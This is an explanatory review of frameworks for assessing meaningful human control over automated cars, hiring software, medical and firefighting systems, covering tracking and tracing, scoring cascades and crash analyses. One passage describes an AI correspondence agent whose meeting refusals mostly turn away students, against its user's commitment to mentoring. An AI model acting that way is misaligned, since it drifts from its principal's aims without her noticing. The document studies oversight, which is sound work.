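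How distal a reason is depends on its timing and complexity. More distal reasons usually arise earlier and are made up of simpler ones, as a plan to drive home consists of turns, lane changes and changes of speed. Several reasons can explain the same movement. A car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, and because she wants to sleep before a day at work.

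The scale from proximal to distal reasons is ordinal at best. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars may wait 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to avoid a crater is still the most proximal reason. Even the order can be unclear, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give no rule for combining time with complexity. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a passenger's simple standing instruction from last year to avoid toll roads is more proximal than this morning's complicated plan to visit three relatives.

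### A car that obeys the wrong reason

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, and its driver died. The company argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car, despite several warnings. The car did track his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it failed to track his wish to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, and it had not detected earlier that he was in no state to intervene, so it never slowed down and pulled over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to what people want.

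The same analysis works for an invented driver who is late for work and wants to do 130 km/h where the limit is 100. If the car obeys her, it tracks her proximal intention to speed up. It fails to track a distal reason, the legislature's concern for safety, which the speed limit expresses. To tell which reasons the car responds to, an assessor can change one at a time and compare the car with another that has a speed limiter:

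| Speed the driver asks for | Legal limit | Speed of the obedient car | Speed of the car with a limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 130 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| 130 | 80 | 130 | 80 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The obedient car changes speed only when the driver's wish changes. The other car also responds to the law, and the last row shows that it still follows the driver's wish when that wish does not conflict with the law. It can do this without understanding the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio respond similarly to the objection that machines cannot recognise reasons. They argue that the people, roads and rules around a machine are part of the system, and that designers can build in the right response.

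The limiter follows an illustrative two-rule scheme. The system first rules out any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then responds to the most proximal reason that remains. This scheme favours safety over individual freedom, and other schemes could do the reverse.

One of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories shows how far the scheme could go. John is tired and wants to drive past a crash, although he knows he has a duty to help. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily campaigning for such cars, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

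The scheme gives no clear answer when two distal reasons conflict. If the hurried driver has a bleeding passenger and is heading for a hospital, saving a life and obeying the speed limit are both at the far end of the scale. The scale measures distance, which is a poor guide to importance. An assessor can establish which reasons the car responds to, but needs another way to decide which should take priority.

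### Four properties to look for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted properties that engineers could design for in any field. The thirteen researchers came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They took meaningful human control as the goal and tracking and tracing as the principle behind it. They then brainstormed ways to achieve them and grouped the ideas into four properties.

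One of the two example systems selects job applicants. Applicants answer set questions on video, and software scores their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The software was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets the pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

The first property is an explicit moral operating domain. Carmakers already define the roads and conditions in which their automation is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the moral reasons the system ought to respect there. For the hiring system, these could include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. An assessor can check whether a written domain exists, whom its drafters consulted, and whether the system stays within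 its technical limits, such as a geofenced area for a drone. Deciding whether the document names the right reasons takes judgement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred and reject a simple yes-or-no check.

The second is that people and software have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. It is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. An assessor could pause a simulation, ask the driver who is steering, and compare the answer with the software's internal state. In the hiring case, managers could rank twenty recorded interviews for teamwork, and the assessor could compare their ranking with the software's. A close match would not be enough, because the managers and the software may share a bias. Someone must also judge how much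 each side needs to represent, such as whether the car's software needs only a pedestrian's direction or also the pedestrian's age and intentions.

The third property is that people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and others:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

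Nobody should be responsible for what they have no authority to change, or have authority over what they are unable to do. Of ability, authority and responsibility, authority is the easiest to observe, in job descriptions and software permissions. An assessor could test ability with planted errors, as in the test for automation bias. Responsibility is a moral judgement, and the three have no common unit, so the rule is less mathematical than it looks. It is still useful for finding obvious violations, such as making a manager answer for every rejection when they see the scores only after the selection is over.

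The fourth property is an explicit link between the system's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone making a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and it should be easy to identify the human decisions behind any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want tracing to be open to inspection.

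An assessor could pick ten rejected applicants and time how long it takes to find out who set the pass mark and who chose the training data. Awareness is harder to establish, since a signature is weak evidence of what the signer understood. In a large organisation, even a perfect log might list forty contributors without showing how much responsibility each one has.

The derivation is good evidence of coverage, which is one part of construct validity. An assessor who works through all four properties will not reduce human control to reaction time. Researchers later based questionnaire items on the properties for a driving simulator experiment. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough. A system that completely lacks one of them therefore fails, but there is no definite verdict on a system that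 has all four to some degree.

### Calvert's nine principles

Calvert finds it striking that Kwik's framework for weapons focuses on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon, such as those in government. Calvert's own framework is meant to include everyone with influence over the system.

Its method is conceptual synthesis, which takes existing concepts apart and combines the pieces into a new model. Calvert first reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, chosen from a shortlist of seven safety-critical fields. The next step was to compare meaningful human control with five related concepts, among them certification and "contestable AI", which means systems whose decisions people can challenge. Six experts advised on which concepts to include. Calvert then derived nine principles and built the framework on them:

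1. Distinguish proximal from distal influence.
2. Satisfy the tracing condition.
3. Satisfy the tracking condition.
4. Consider the whole system, including the organisations around the machine.
5. Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them.
6. Provide for improvement, through experience at the proximal end and deliberate changes by designers or regulators at the distal end.
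7. Involve a broad range of stakeholders.
8. Make clear how people and machines share control or pass it to each other.
9. Build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not become a catastrophe.

Some of these principles set criteria that a system can fail to meet, such as tracing and redundancy. The first, fourth and fifth are instructions to the analyst, so it would make no sense to score a hospital on them.

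The principle of redundancy shows an advantage of the method. Calvert notes that redundancy was not part of the theory of meaningful human control and added it after looking at related concepts, so a derivation from tracking and tracing alone would probably have missed it. However, the resulting list of principles also depends on what the reviewer reads. Conceptual synthesis does not aim for an exhaustive search, and a reviewer who read different work might have arrived at eight or eleven principles.

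The framework arranges the actors in three layers. The innermost layer contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer contains designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the technology's surroundings. The outermost layer contains governments, regulators and society.

Calvert's procedure for diagramming a particular system has five parts. Suppose a hospital uses software that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays.

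The analyst first identifies the sub-systems and marks each as proximal or distal. The software and the radiologist are proximal, while the manufacturer, the hospital's management and the regulator are distal.

The second part covers the proximal process, meaning who can directly control the software and whether they can get better at controlling it. The radiologist can overrule the software, but she cannot learn when overruling it is a mistake if nobody tells her which of the patients she sent home turned out to have cancer.

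In the distal process, the manufacturer can release an update, the regulator can restrict the software's use, and the hospital can change how suspicious a shadow must look before the software flags it.

For tracing, the analyst draws the chain of control from each person to the software and asks what that person knows. Suppose an IT manager raised the threshold because staff complained about too many alerts, and doesn't know how many tumours the software now misses. The radiologists understand what a missed tumour means, but nobody told them about the change. The chain is broken there, although a second radiologist who reads every X-ray without the software would provide some redundancy.

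In the last part, tracking, the analyst lists the reasons the software should respond to, such as patients' fear of a missed tumour and the hospital's wish to avoid needless scans, and looks for ways to check that the software responds to them.

An assessor who examined only the radiologist's screen and training would have missed the broken chain. However, the result is still a diagram, with no score or pass mark. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing and excludes the software's technical design from the framework. Calvert and others had earlier proposed the evaluation cascade, a way to score tracing in automated driving.

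### Oversight before, during and after use

Calvert's layers resemble those of the Comprehensive Human Oversight framework, which Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum proposed in 2021 for autonomous weapons. The framework has a technical layer, a socio-technical layer in which people use the technology, and a governance layer in which institutions oversee that use. Each layer is divided into three phases, before, during and after deployment, which gives a grid of nine blocks. Each block should contain a control mechanism. The grid's purpose is accountability, which Verdiesen and her co-authors understand as an obligation to explain one's actions to a forum such as a court or a parliament.

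Calvert thinks the grid is too closely tied to accountability for weapons to suit autonomous systems in general. Calvert also rejects the accompanying complaint that meaningful human control is mainly about an operator and a weapon, because later work brought in designers and institutions. The complaint seems out of date, but the grid's phases are useful. In the hospital, the block for governance after deployment should show who investigates a missed tumour and who has to answer their questions. An analyst could complete Calvert's diagram, with every chain of control in place, and never notice that nobody has this duty. An empty block is hard to overlook, and two assessors would probably agree that it is empty, though they would agree less often on whether the mechanism in a full block works.

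### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

All these frameworks depend on tracking reasons, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use "reasons" to cover intentions, plans, norms and values. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this hides an important ambiguity between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Both kinds of reason occur at every point on the proximity scale, since people can be wrong about long-term plans, such as a career, as well as immediate actions, such as making a turn.

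Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which underlies the tracking condition, requires it. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will bring a high, so they would be fully in control if motivating reasons were enough. According to that theory, however, they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

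Testing for normative rather than motivating reasons can reverse which car scores higher. Suppose an assessor puts a driver through 20 simulated situations. In 15 of them, what she wants to do at that moment is also what she has good reason to do. In the other five she is mistaken, for instance because she has not seen a cyclist. A car that always obeys her scores 20 out of 20 for motivating reasons and 15 for normative ones. A car that overrides her only in those five situations scores 15 for motivating reasons and 20 for normative ones.

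The two versions of the test also need different sets of correct answers. The driver can report what she wanted, but someone else has to decide what she had reason to do. The two sets differ less if the assessor also counts her more distal wishes, such as her wish not to hit a cyclist. They still differ in cases like John's, where the driver knows his duty but has no wish to do it.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that tracking only normative reasons can be too strict. For example, a gambling addict might tell a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse.

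A defender of Veluwenkamp could reply that the passenger's right to choose his destination is itself a normative reason. That is plausible, but an assessor would then have to weigh the right against the child's future before scoring the car. Kozlovski suggests that a moral operating domain could help by specifying that the car does not evaluate destinations. This would make scoring much easier, because whoever writes the domain would already have made that judgement.

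Veluwenkamp argues that normative reasons also create a problem for assigning responsibility. According to utilitarians, a reason to prevent suffering is a reason for everybody. If so, a car that responds to it tracks the reasons of the driver, the designer and the operator equally, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible.

Defenders of the framework could deny that reasons are shared in this way. They could also return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then the theory of responsibility would no longer support their framework. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. An assessor who accepts this should report tracking and tracing separately, because averaging them would mix a finding about the system's behaviour with a finding about who must answer for it.

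### Writing the reasons down in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts Veluwenkamp's normative reading for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she approved each action, but she could miss what matters to her if she reviewed only overall patterns. In one week the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students, because they ask at short notice. This pattern conflicts with her commitment to mentoring, a distal reason, although no single refusal does.

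One proposal is for a person to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer the worry about shared reasons. The supervisor has a duty to mentor these students because of her role, so the agent is tracking reasons that belong to that role. They accept that this answer covers only cases where somebody has such a role.

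A written agenda makes tracking much easier to test, since the agent's behaviour should change when the agenda does. Suppose the agent receives 200 requests for meetings, 30 from students, and declines 18 of the students' requests (60%) and 22 of the others (13%). An assessor adds a line to the agenda that gives students priority and reruns the same requests in a simulation. The agent is tracking the new line if it now declines only 4 of the students' requests, but not if it still declines 18.

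This test measures whether the agent follows the agenda the research leader wrote. If she forgot to mention students, the agent could follow it perfectly and still fail to track a normative reason. Baum and colleagues also expect that reasonable people in comparable positions may write different agendas, even after careful thought.

### When assessors disagree

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and Calvert report no trial in which independent assessors applied their criteria to the same system. Even if the criteria cover the concept well, their reliability is therefore unknown.

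Kozlovski's main argument suggests that some disagreement would be hard to remove. Often the reasons for two options make neither better, but don't make them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Kozlovski imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over grievances such as unpaid wages. Kozlovski finds it absurd to give every consideration a numerical weight and calculate the best response, because several responses may be reasonable and no calculation can show that one is best.

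Kozlovski also applies this criticism to the proximity scale, arguing that it gives each reason a value in a unit that may not exist. This is partly unfair, since the two-rule scheme only needs the reasons to be ranked. But the case of the hurried driver with the bleeding passenger shows that even ranking them may be impossible.

Tracing has a similar problem. If software recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, a doctor who must justify the decision needs to know why. An explanation based only on A's age does not help much when other facts favour B. The doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in, and the log that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for would have to record them.

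Two assessors of the hiring software could therefore agree on every fact and still rate it differently, because one cares more about the employer's wish for a diverse workforce and the other about applicants who do not want software to score their faces. To find out where such disagreements come from, researchers could split the task. A group would first settle which reasons the software should respond to and which take priority. Assessors would then work separately and rate only whether the software responds to those reasons as agreed. Disagreement at the second stage would suggest that the criteria are badly worded or the assessors poorly trained, both of which can be fixed. Better wording will not help if the group cannot agree at the first stage.

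## Scoring systems by expert judgement

The evaluation cascade scores only tracing, so it avoids the dispute over which reasons a system should respond to. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) was intended for carmakers, software developers and the authorities that license vehicles and drivers. It is one of a series of Delft studies, published between 2018 and 2020, that assessed human control over automated vehicles mostly by reasoning from theory and earlier research. Other studies in the series counted the tasks left to drivers and examined crashes and truck platoons.

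### How the cascade works

An assessor lists everyone who might have control over the vehicle, such as its driver and its designer, and scores each of them from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

- A, operational control: how far they are working the steering, brakes and accelerator. Software can also receive a score here.
- B, human involvement: how far a human takes part.
- C, understanding of the system: how well they can understand and use it.
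- D, understanding of moral responsibility: how well they grasp that they may have to answer for what the vehicle does.

Aspects C and D are the two kinds of understanding that tracing requires. A and B come first because there is nothing to trace unless someone or something is driving and a human is involved.

For each aspect, the assessor keeps only the highest score. The reasoning is that if one agent performs an aspect perfectly, the others' scores on it matter less. The assessor then works down from A to D, carrying the lowest value along. If M(A) is the highest score on aspect A, and so on, the results R are:

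R(A) = M(A)

R(B) = min(M(B), R(A))

R(C) = min(M(C), R(B))

R(D) = min(M(D), R(C))

The final score, R(D), is the smallest of the four M values, so the order of the aspects affects only the intermediate results.

One published example is a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or software can drive:

| Aspect | Score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|
| A, operational control | 5 | 5 |
| B, human involvement | 4 | 4 |
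| C, understanding of the system | 2 | 2 |
| D, understanding of moral responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The vehicle gets 2 out of 5. Something is clearly driving it and a human is clearly involved, but nobody understands well what it does in practice or what their own responsibility for it is.

That reading should be treated with caution, because once aspect C has scored 2, the carried-down result for D cannot be higher. If the published 2 for D is such a result, the best individual score for moral responsibility could have been anything from 2 to 5, and a manufacturer who responded with ethics training might be addressing a problem that didn't exist.

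### Two people who each understand half

A hypothetical case shows a worse problem with the cascade. A driver accepts responsibility for a car she barely understands, while its designer understands the car perfectly but thinks the driver is responsible for whatever happens on the road.

| | A | B | C | D | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Designer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
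| Highest score | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The cascade gives this car 4 out of 5, although neither person scores above 1 on their own weakest aspect. Tracing fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding, as with the programmers and commanders whose weapon hit the wrong people. The cascade does not detect this because it discards who earned each score before it compares the aspects. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes the method without any step that checks that the high scores belong to the same person.

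An assessor could instead take each person's lowest score and then the highest of those, which gives 1. This result can never be higher than the cascade's, because nobody's lowest score can exceed the highest score on any single aspect.

The alternative is too strict, however, when applied to all four aspects. Suppose the designer comes to accept full responsibility for the car, raising her score on D from 1 to 5. She now has both kinds of understanding, so tracing is satisfied. But her lowest score is still 1 because she isn't steering, which tracing doesn't require her to do.

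It would be better to combine only C and D within each person:

score = min(M(A), M(B), the best person's lower score on C and D)

| Rule | Before the designer accepts responsibility | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 4 | 4 |
| Each person's lowest score on all four aspects | 1 | 1 |
| Each person's lower score on C and D, then A and B | 1 | 4 |

Only the last rule registers the change.

The amended rule is also harder to game. Under the cascade, adding people to the list can raise the score but never lower it. A manufacturer whose best scores are 4, 4, 5 and 1 could list a company ethicist who has never seen the car and scores 0, 0, 0 and 5. This would raise the total from 1 to 4. Under the amended rule, the ethicist's lower score on C and D is 0, so adding him changes nothing.

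### The scores and the scorers

The cascade suits ordinal scores because it never averages them and takes only the highest and lowest values, which depend only on order. But it also requires the assessor to compare scores across aspects, which assumes that a 3 for understanding the system (C) means as much as a 3 for understanding one's responsibility (D). Suppose a vehicle's best scores are 3 on C and 4 on D, and the others are higher. The vehicle gets 3, and its weakness is understanding of the system. If stricter wording for D lowered that 4 to a 2, the vehicle would get 2 and its weakness would appear to be moral awareness, although nobody's abilities had changed.

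Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, describe human control as "a ratio rather than in binary terms". They presumably mean that control comes in degrees, which is reasonable. But the cascade's scores are not mathematical ratios. A vehicle that scores 2 out of 5 does not have 40% of full human control, or half as much as one that scores 4.

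Calvert and Mecacci also broke tracing into smaller parts. They divided knowledge into training and experience, which cover formal lessons, reading the manual and how often the driver has met a given kind of traffic event. Moral awareness covers knowing generally accepted values and being clear about one's own role. Two assessors using such a list would at least look for the same things.

The cascade's result also depends on who does the scoring. According to Verhagen and colleagues, the people involved or a third party can do it, before or after the system is in use. Drivers seem a poor choice for aspect C, since those who don't know a system's limits may not realise it. Verhagen and colleagues call the scores subjective and cite no test of whether different scorers agree.

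Such a test would have to compare all the scores. One assessor might give a vehicle 5, 4, 2 and 2, and another might give it 3, 3, 2 and 4. Both overall scores would be 2, even though the assessors disagree on three of the four aspects.

### What experts made of it

The cascade has since been used mainly in work on firefighting robots. Verhagen and colleagues held an online focus group with five experts on meaningful human control, one each from engineering, law and human factors, and two from computer science. The experts discussed six deliberately provocative statements, half of them about measuring tracing, for about an hour and a half.

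Most of the experts considered the cascade a valuable but imperfect tool for quantifying tracing, and none knew of a better one. Some thought it missed parts of tracing and would need adapting to each setting. All agreed that the individual scores were more informative than the total.

This is mild support for the method. The experts discussed the cascade but did not use it to score a system, and a single researcher coded the transcript. Four of the five experts had published on operationalising human control, and the field is small, so they may have been judging their own or their colleagues' work.

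The experts also rejected a pass mark, arguing that the scores were too subjective to support one and that designers should aim for the highest score they can get. That is sensible advice for designers, but a licensing authority has to approve or refuse a vehicle, and without a pass mark it will do so by a standard that no one else can see.

### The cascade for a firefighting robot

Verhagen and colleagues later proposed a version of the cascade for a robot that searches burning buildings. The robot makes routine decisions and hands a human operator the morally sensitive ones, such as whether to send firefighters into an unsafe building to rescue a victim. The operator supervises the robot and can step in at any time.

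They propose supplementing the subjective scores with tests. To assess the operator's involvement, testers would pause a simulation at random moments and ask her what was happening. The percentage of correct answers would measure her awareness. Similar questions about the robot would measure how well she understood it. An interview afterwards would cover moral responsibility. Testers would also count how many outcomes complied with firefighting guidelines.

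Her ability to work with the robot would depend partly on whether she stepped in when it made a moral decision it should have left to her. If this happened 20 times and she intervened 14 times, her hit rate would be 70%. If she also intervened 21 times when there was no need, only 14 of her 35 interventions, or 40%, would have been necessary. Two of the experts considered unnecessary interventions unimportant for human control. But an operator who overrode every decision would have a hit rate of 100% without understanding any of them, so it seems wise that the proposal includes both figures.

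This is clearly better than asking an assessor to pick a number. However, the cascade has to compare the test results with the interview score, and Verhagen and colleagues do not specify how to convert a hit rate of 70% to a score from 0 to 5.

They also show why the total is a poor guide to what needs fixing. In their example, an overloaded operator has results of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower total but may be easier to help. She might lack only the ability to interact with the robot, and receiving fewer messages from it could restore that ability. The inexperienced operator could be weak in three respects.

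The adapted cascade scores only one person, the operator, so it cannot combine two half-qualified people into one good score. But several of the experts pointed out that designers matter too, because a system may be under human control through its design. If assessors score the designer as well, the cascade can again produce a good score from two half-qualified people.

### Counting what drivers must be able to do

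In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) took a different approach to judging whether drivers are fit for their role. They counted the things a driver must be able to do at each SAE level of automation and sorted them into three categories defined by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skills are actions people perform without conscious attention, rules are procedures they consciously recall, and knowledge is what they use to reason through unfamiliar situations.

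The baseline is a newly licensed European driver in a car without automation. Heikoop and colleagues took 128 skills, from checking the tyre pressure to merging into traffic, from a European working group on driving tests, and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic. No standard list of knowledge existed, so they compiled 65 items from documents on advanced driving courses, such as how to recognise and handle a skid. They then estimated how many of these skills, rules and knowledge items each level of automation would remove and what it would add.

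| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |
| 4 | 0–40 | 29–51 | 0 or unknown |
| 5 | 0–39 | 0–29 | 0 |

At levels 1 and 2, automation removes up to 14 skills but adds 16 items of knowledge. The driver has to understand which tasks are hers, cooperate with the system, and know when it is safe to do something else. The car also takes over tasks that people already do well, such as braking smoothly behind another car.

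The ranges are widest at level 3 because that level covers very different systems. If the car drives itself only in traffic jams, the driver still needs every skill needed at level 2. If it drives itself nearly everywhere, only 43 skills remain in use, mostly preparations such as checking the oil and cleaning the windows.

Level 3 is also where Heikoop and colleagues found the critical mismatch. The driver of the most capable level 3 car may go months without using 85 of the 128 skills, and unused skills deteriorate until she has to think them through as if they were new. Yet she is still the fall-back, so in an emergency she may need any of them within seconds. From level 4 she uses even fewer skills, but nobody expects her to take over.

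The exact numbers deserve little weight. Checking the oil counts as much as emergency braking, and an analyst who split merging into three separate skills would get a different total. Most of the baseline came from documents, but the figures for the higher levels are largely inferred, and Heikoop and colleagues mark most of those for levels 4 and 5 as uncertain. They also acknowledge that the framework has not been tested empirically. However, the level 3 mismatch doesn't depend much on the exact count, and would remain if the true figure were 60 skills or 100.

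Heikoop and colleagues conclude that, as automation increases, designers or control-room operators become better candidates than drivers for satisfying the tracing condition. They plausibly understand the system better than drivers do, but they must also accept responsibility for what it does. Heikoop later ran a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners did not think more training would solve this, because monitoring a machine takes extensive practice and suits only some people.

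### Three crashes

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) looks for failures of control in three real crashes. The first is the 2016 Florida crash in which a Tesla hit a lorry. In the second, in Arizona in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle. In the third, two months later in California, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries.

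They first asked who had operational control, and in all three cases the answer was the software. The drivers were supposed to watch the road and step in, but none of them did anything that affected the car's movement until the last second, at best.

Calvert and colleagues next applied the tracking condition. People want a car to brake or swerve before it hits someone, and none of the three cars did so effectively. The researchers concluded that none was under meaningful human control.

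This step is too quick, because almost nobody wants a crash. By this reasoning, nearly every crash would count as a failure of tracking, including one caused by a burst tyre. One of the experts in the firefighting study warned against this inference, since a person in full control can also make a mistake. The official report on the California crash was still pending, and Calvert and colleagues relied on police statements in the media. They listed the cause as unconfirmed but reached the same verdict as for the other two crashes. A test of tracking would also have needed data from trips on which nothing went wrong.

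In the Arizona crash, the system worked as people had set it up. They had left emergency braking to the operator, whom the car would not warn. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. With 1.3 seconds left, the software determined that the car needed to brake, but emergency braking was disabled and the system was not designed to alert the operator. She was distracted and reacted less than a second before the collision.

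For tracing, Calvert and colleagues began with the drivers. It was unclear how well they had been trained. Because people monitor machines poorly, it was also highly doubtful that the drivers could properly appreciate what the car could do and how fast they could respond. The drivers could more easily have understood that they might be blamed. Similarly, the invented driver scored 1 for understanding her car and 4 for understanding her responsibility.

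The crash analysis has since informed design work. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites it and proposes a framework that gives drivers, occupants, vehicle designers and governments roles in keeping control. Informing design is a better use of the analysis than assigning responsibility for a particular crash, because three crashes can expose weaknesses in a design without showing how common they are.

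### Control in a line of trucks

In a truck platoon, several trucks follow a leader closely enough to reduce air resistance and save fuel. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, considered a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h. The drivers behind the leader may take their hands off the wheel but are supposed to monitor their trucks, although the truck in front blocks almost all of their view.

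A gap of 0.3 seconds is also close to the limit of human reaction time. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed up to 20 seconds to regain a full picture of the traffic, and sometimes more than 30 to prepare to take over. At 80 km/h a truck covers about 440 metres in 20 seconds. They therefore suggest that the lead driver, who can see the road, should handle sudden evasive manoeuvres.

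An assessor who applied the cascade to the whole platoon could easily miss this problem. The lead driver might score well on every aspect, and the drivers behind him would then not count under the rule. Scoring each truck separately would show their position, but the lead driver would have to be listed for every truck, since he influences them all.

Calvert and colleagues also tell a story about blame. A lead driver has had bad experiences with the signposted exit for the port of Rotterdam and decides to take the next one, but doesn't tell anyone. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow him and end up stranded in a provincial town, and the head of the company fires everyone who arrives late.

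The trucks that got lost were responding to the lead driver's plan, which the drivers behind him did not know and could hardly have guessed with a trailer blocking their view. The dismissals look fair if control means only operating one's own truck, since every driver should then have been watching for the exit. Calvert and colleagues recommend that each part of a platoon respond to as many relevant reasons as possible, and that those reasons be as available as possible. Here, showing the lead driver's route on a screen in every cab might have been enough.

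Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* and still saw many unresolved questions about human control. Relevant reasons can also conflict in a platoon. A following driver may want a gap long enough to react in, while the haulier wants a short one to save fuel.

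## Measures computed by formula

The following driver's wish and the haulier's both depend on the length of the gap, so an engineer could write each as a function of that length and compute how well a given gap serves either person. Several groups of researchers have proposed formulas of this kind, which calculate some part of human control from movements or decisions. Anyone who enters the same numbers gets the same result, whereas scorers using the evaluation cascade can disagree. Choosing the inputs and constants still requires judgement, which is easy to overlook.

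### Scoring a car by people's reasons

In a 2020 conceptual model, Calvert and Mecacci suggested initial variables for measuring human control over connected and automated vehicles in mixed traffic. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, objects that they did not tie these variables to evidence about how people drive and cycle, and attempts to do so for one manoeuvre, overtaking a cyclist.

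The work began with interviews of 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The interviews covered which factors should affect how an automated vehicle plans a manoeuvre, and why. The experts' answers yielded 13 categories of reasons, including safety, rule compliance, fairness, comfort and environmental impact. No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, although nearly all the experts worked in Western countries.

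Coders also placed each reason on one of four layers, from moral to operational, which follow the proximity scale. Suryana reports the agreement between coders working separately as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and another reached 0.62 for tactical ones, but agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and no higher than 0.18 for operational ones. The coders settled their differences by discussion. This rare evidence about the reliability of the proximity scale is discouraging, since even people who knew the theory well hardly agreed on two of its four layers.

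The experts also watched a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbade crossing, the opposite lane was empty, and the car's passenger had a meeting to get to. Several experts thought the car should cross the line anyway. Only one, a specialist in law, said outright that it should stay behind the cyclist. Seventeen experts ranked the interests of the cyclist, the passenger and the road policymaker. Twelve put the cyclist first, five put the policymaker first, and none put the passenger first.

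To turn reasons into numbers, Suryana wrote functions that start at 1 and decline exponentially once the car crosses a threshold:

| Person and reason | Score is 1 while | Score after that |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: obeying the lane rule | the car is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
| Cyclist: safety | the car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8) |
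| Cyclist: comfort | the car has spent less than 5 s within 8 m, or is further away | e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 5) |
| Driver: getting there quickly | the car has spent less than 10 s within 12 m, or is further away | e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 10) |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. Suppose the car is 6 metres behind the cyclist and has spent 7 seconds within 8 metres. Safety is e^(−0.2 × 2), or 0.67. Comfort is also 0.67, so the overall score is 0.45. The dissertation prints the safety formula with a sign reversed, which would give a safety score of 1.49 on a scale that ends at 1. If any person's score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path, and its planner may temporarily relax the ban on crossing the line.

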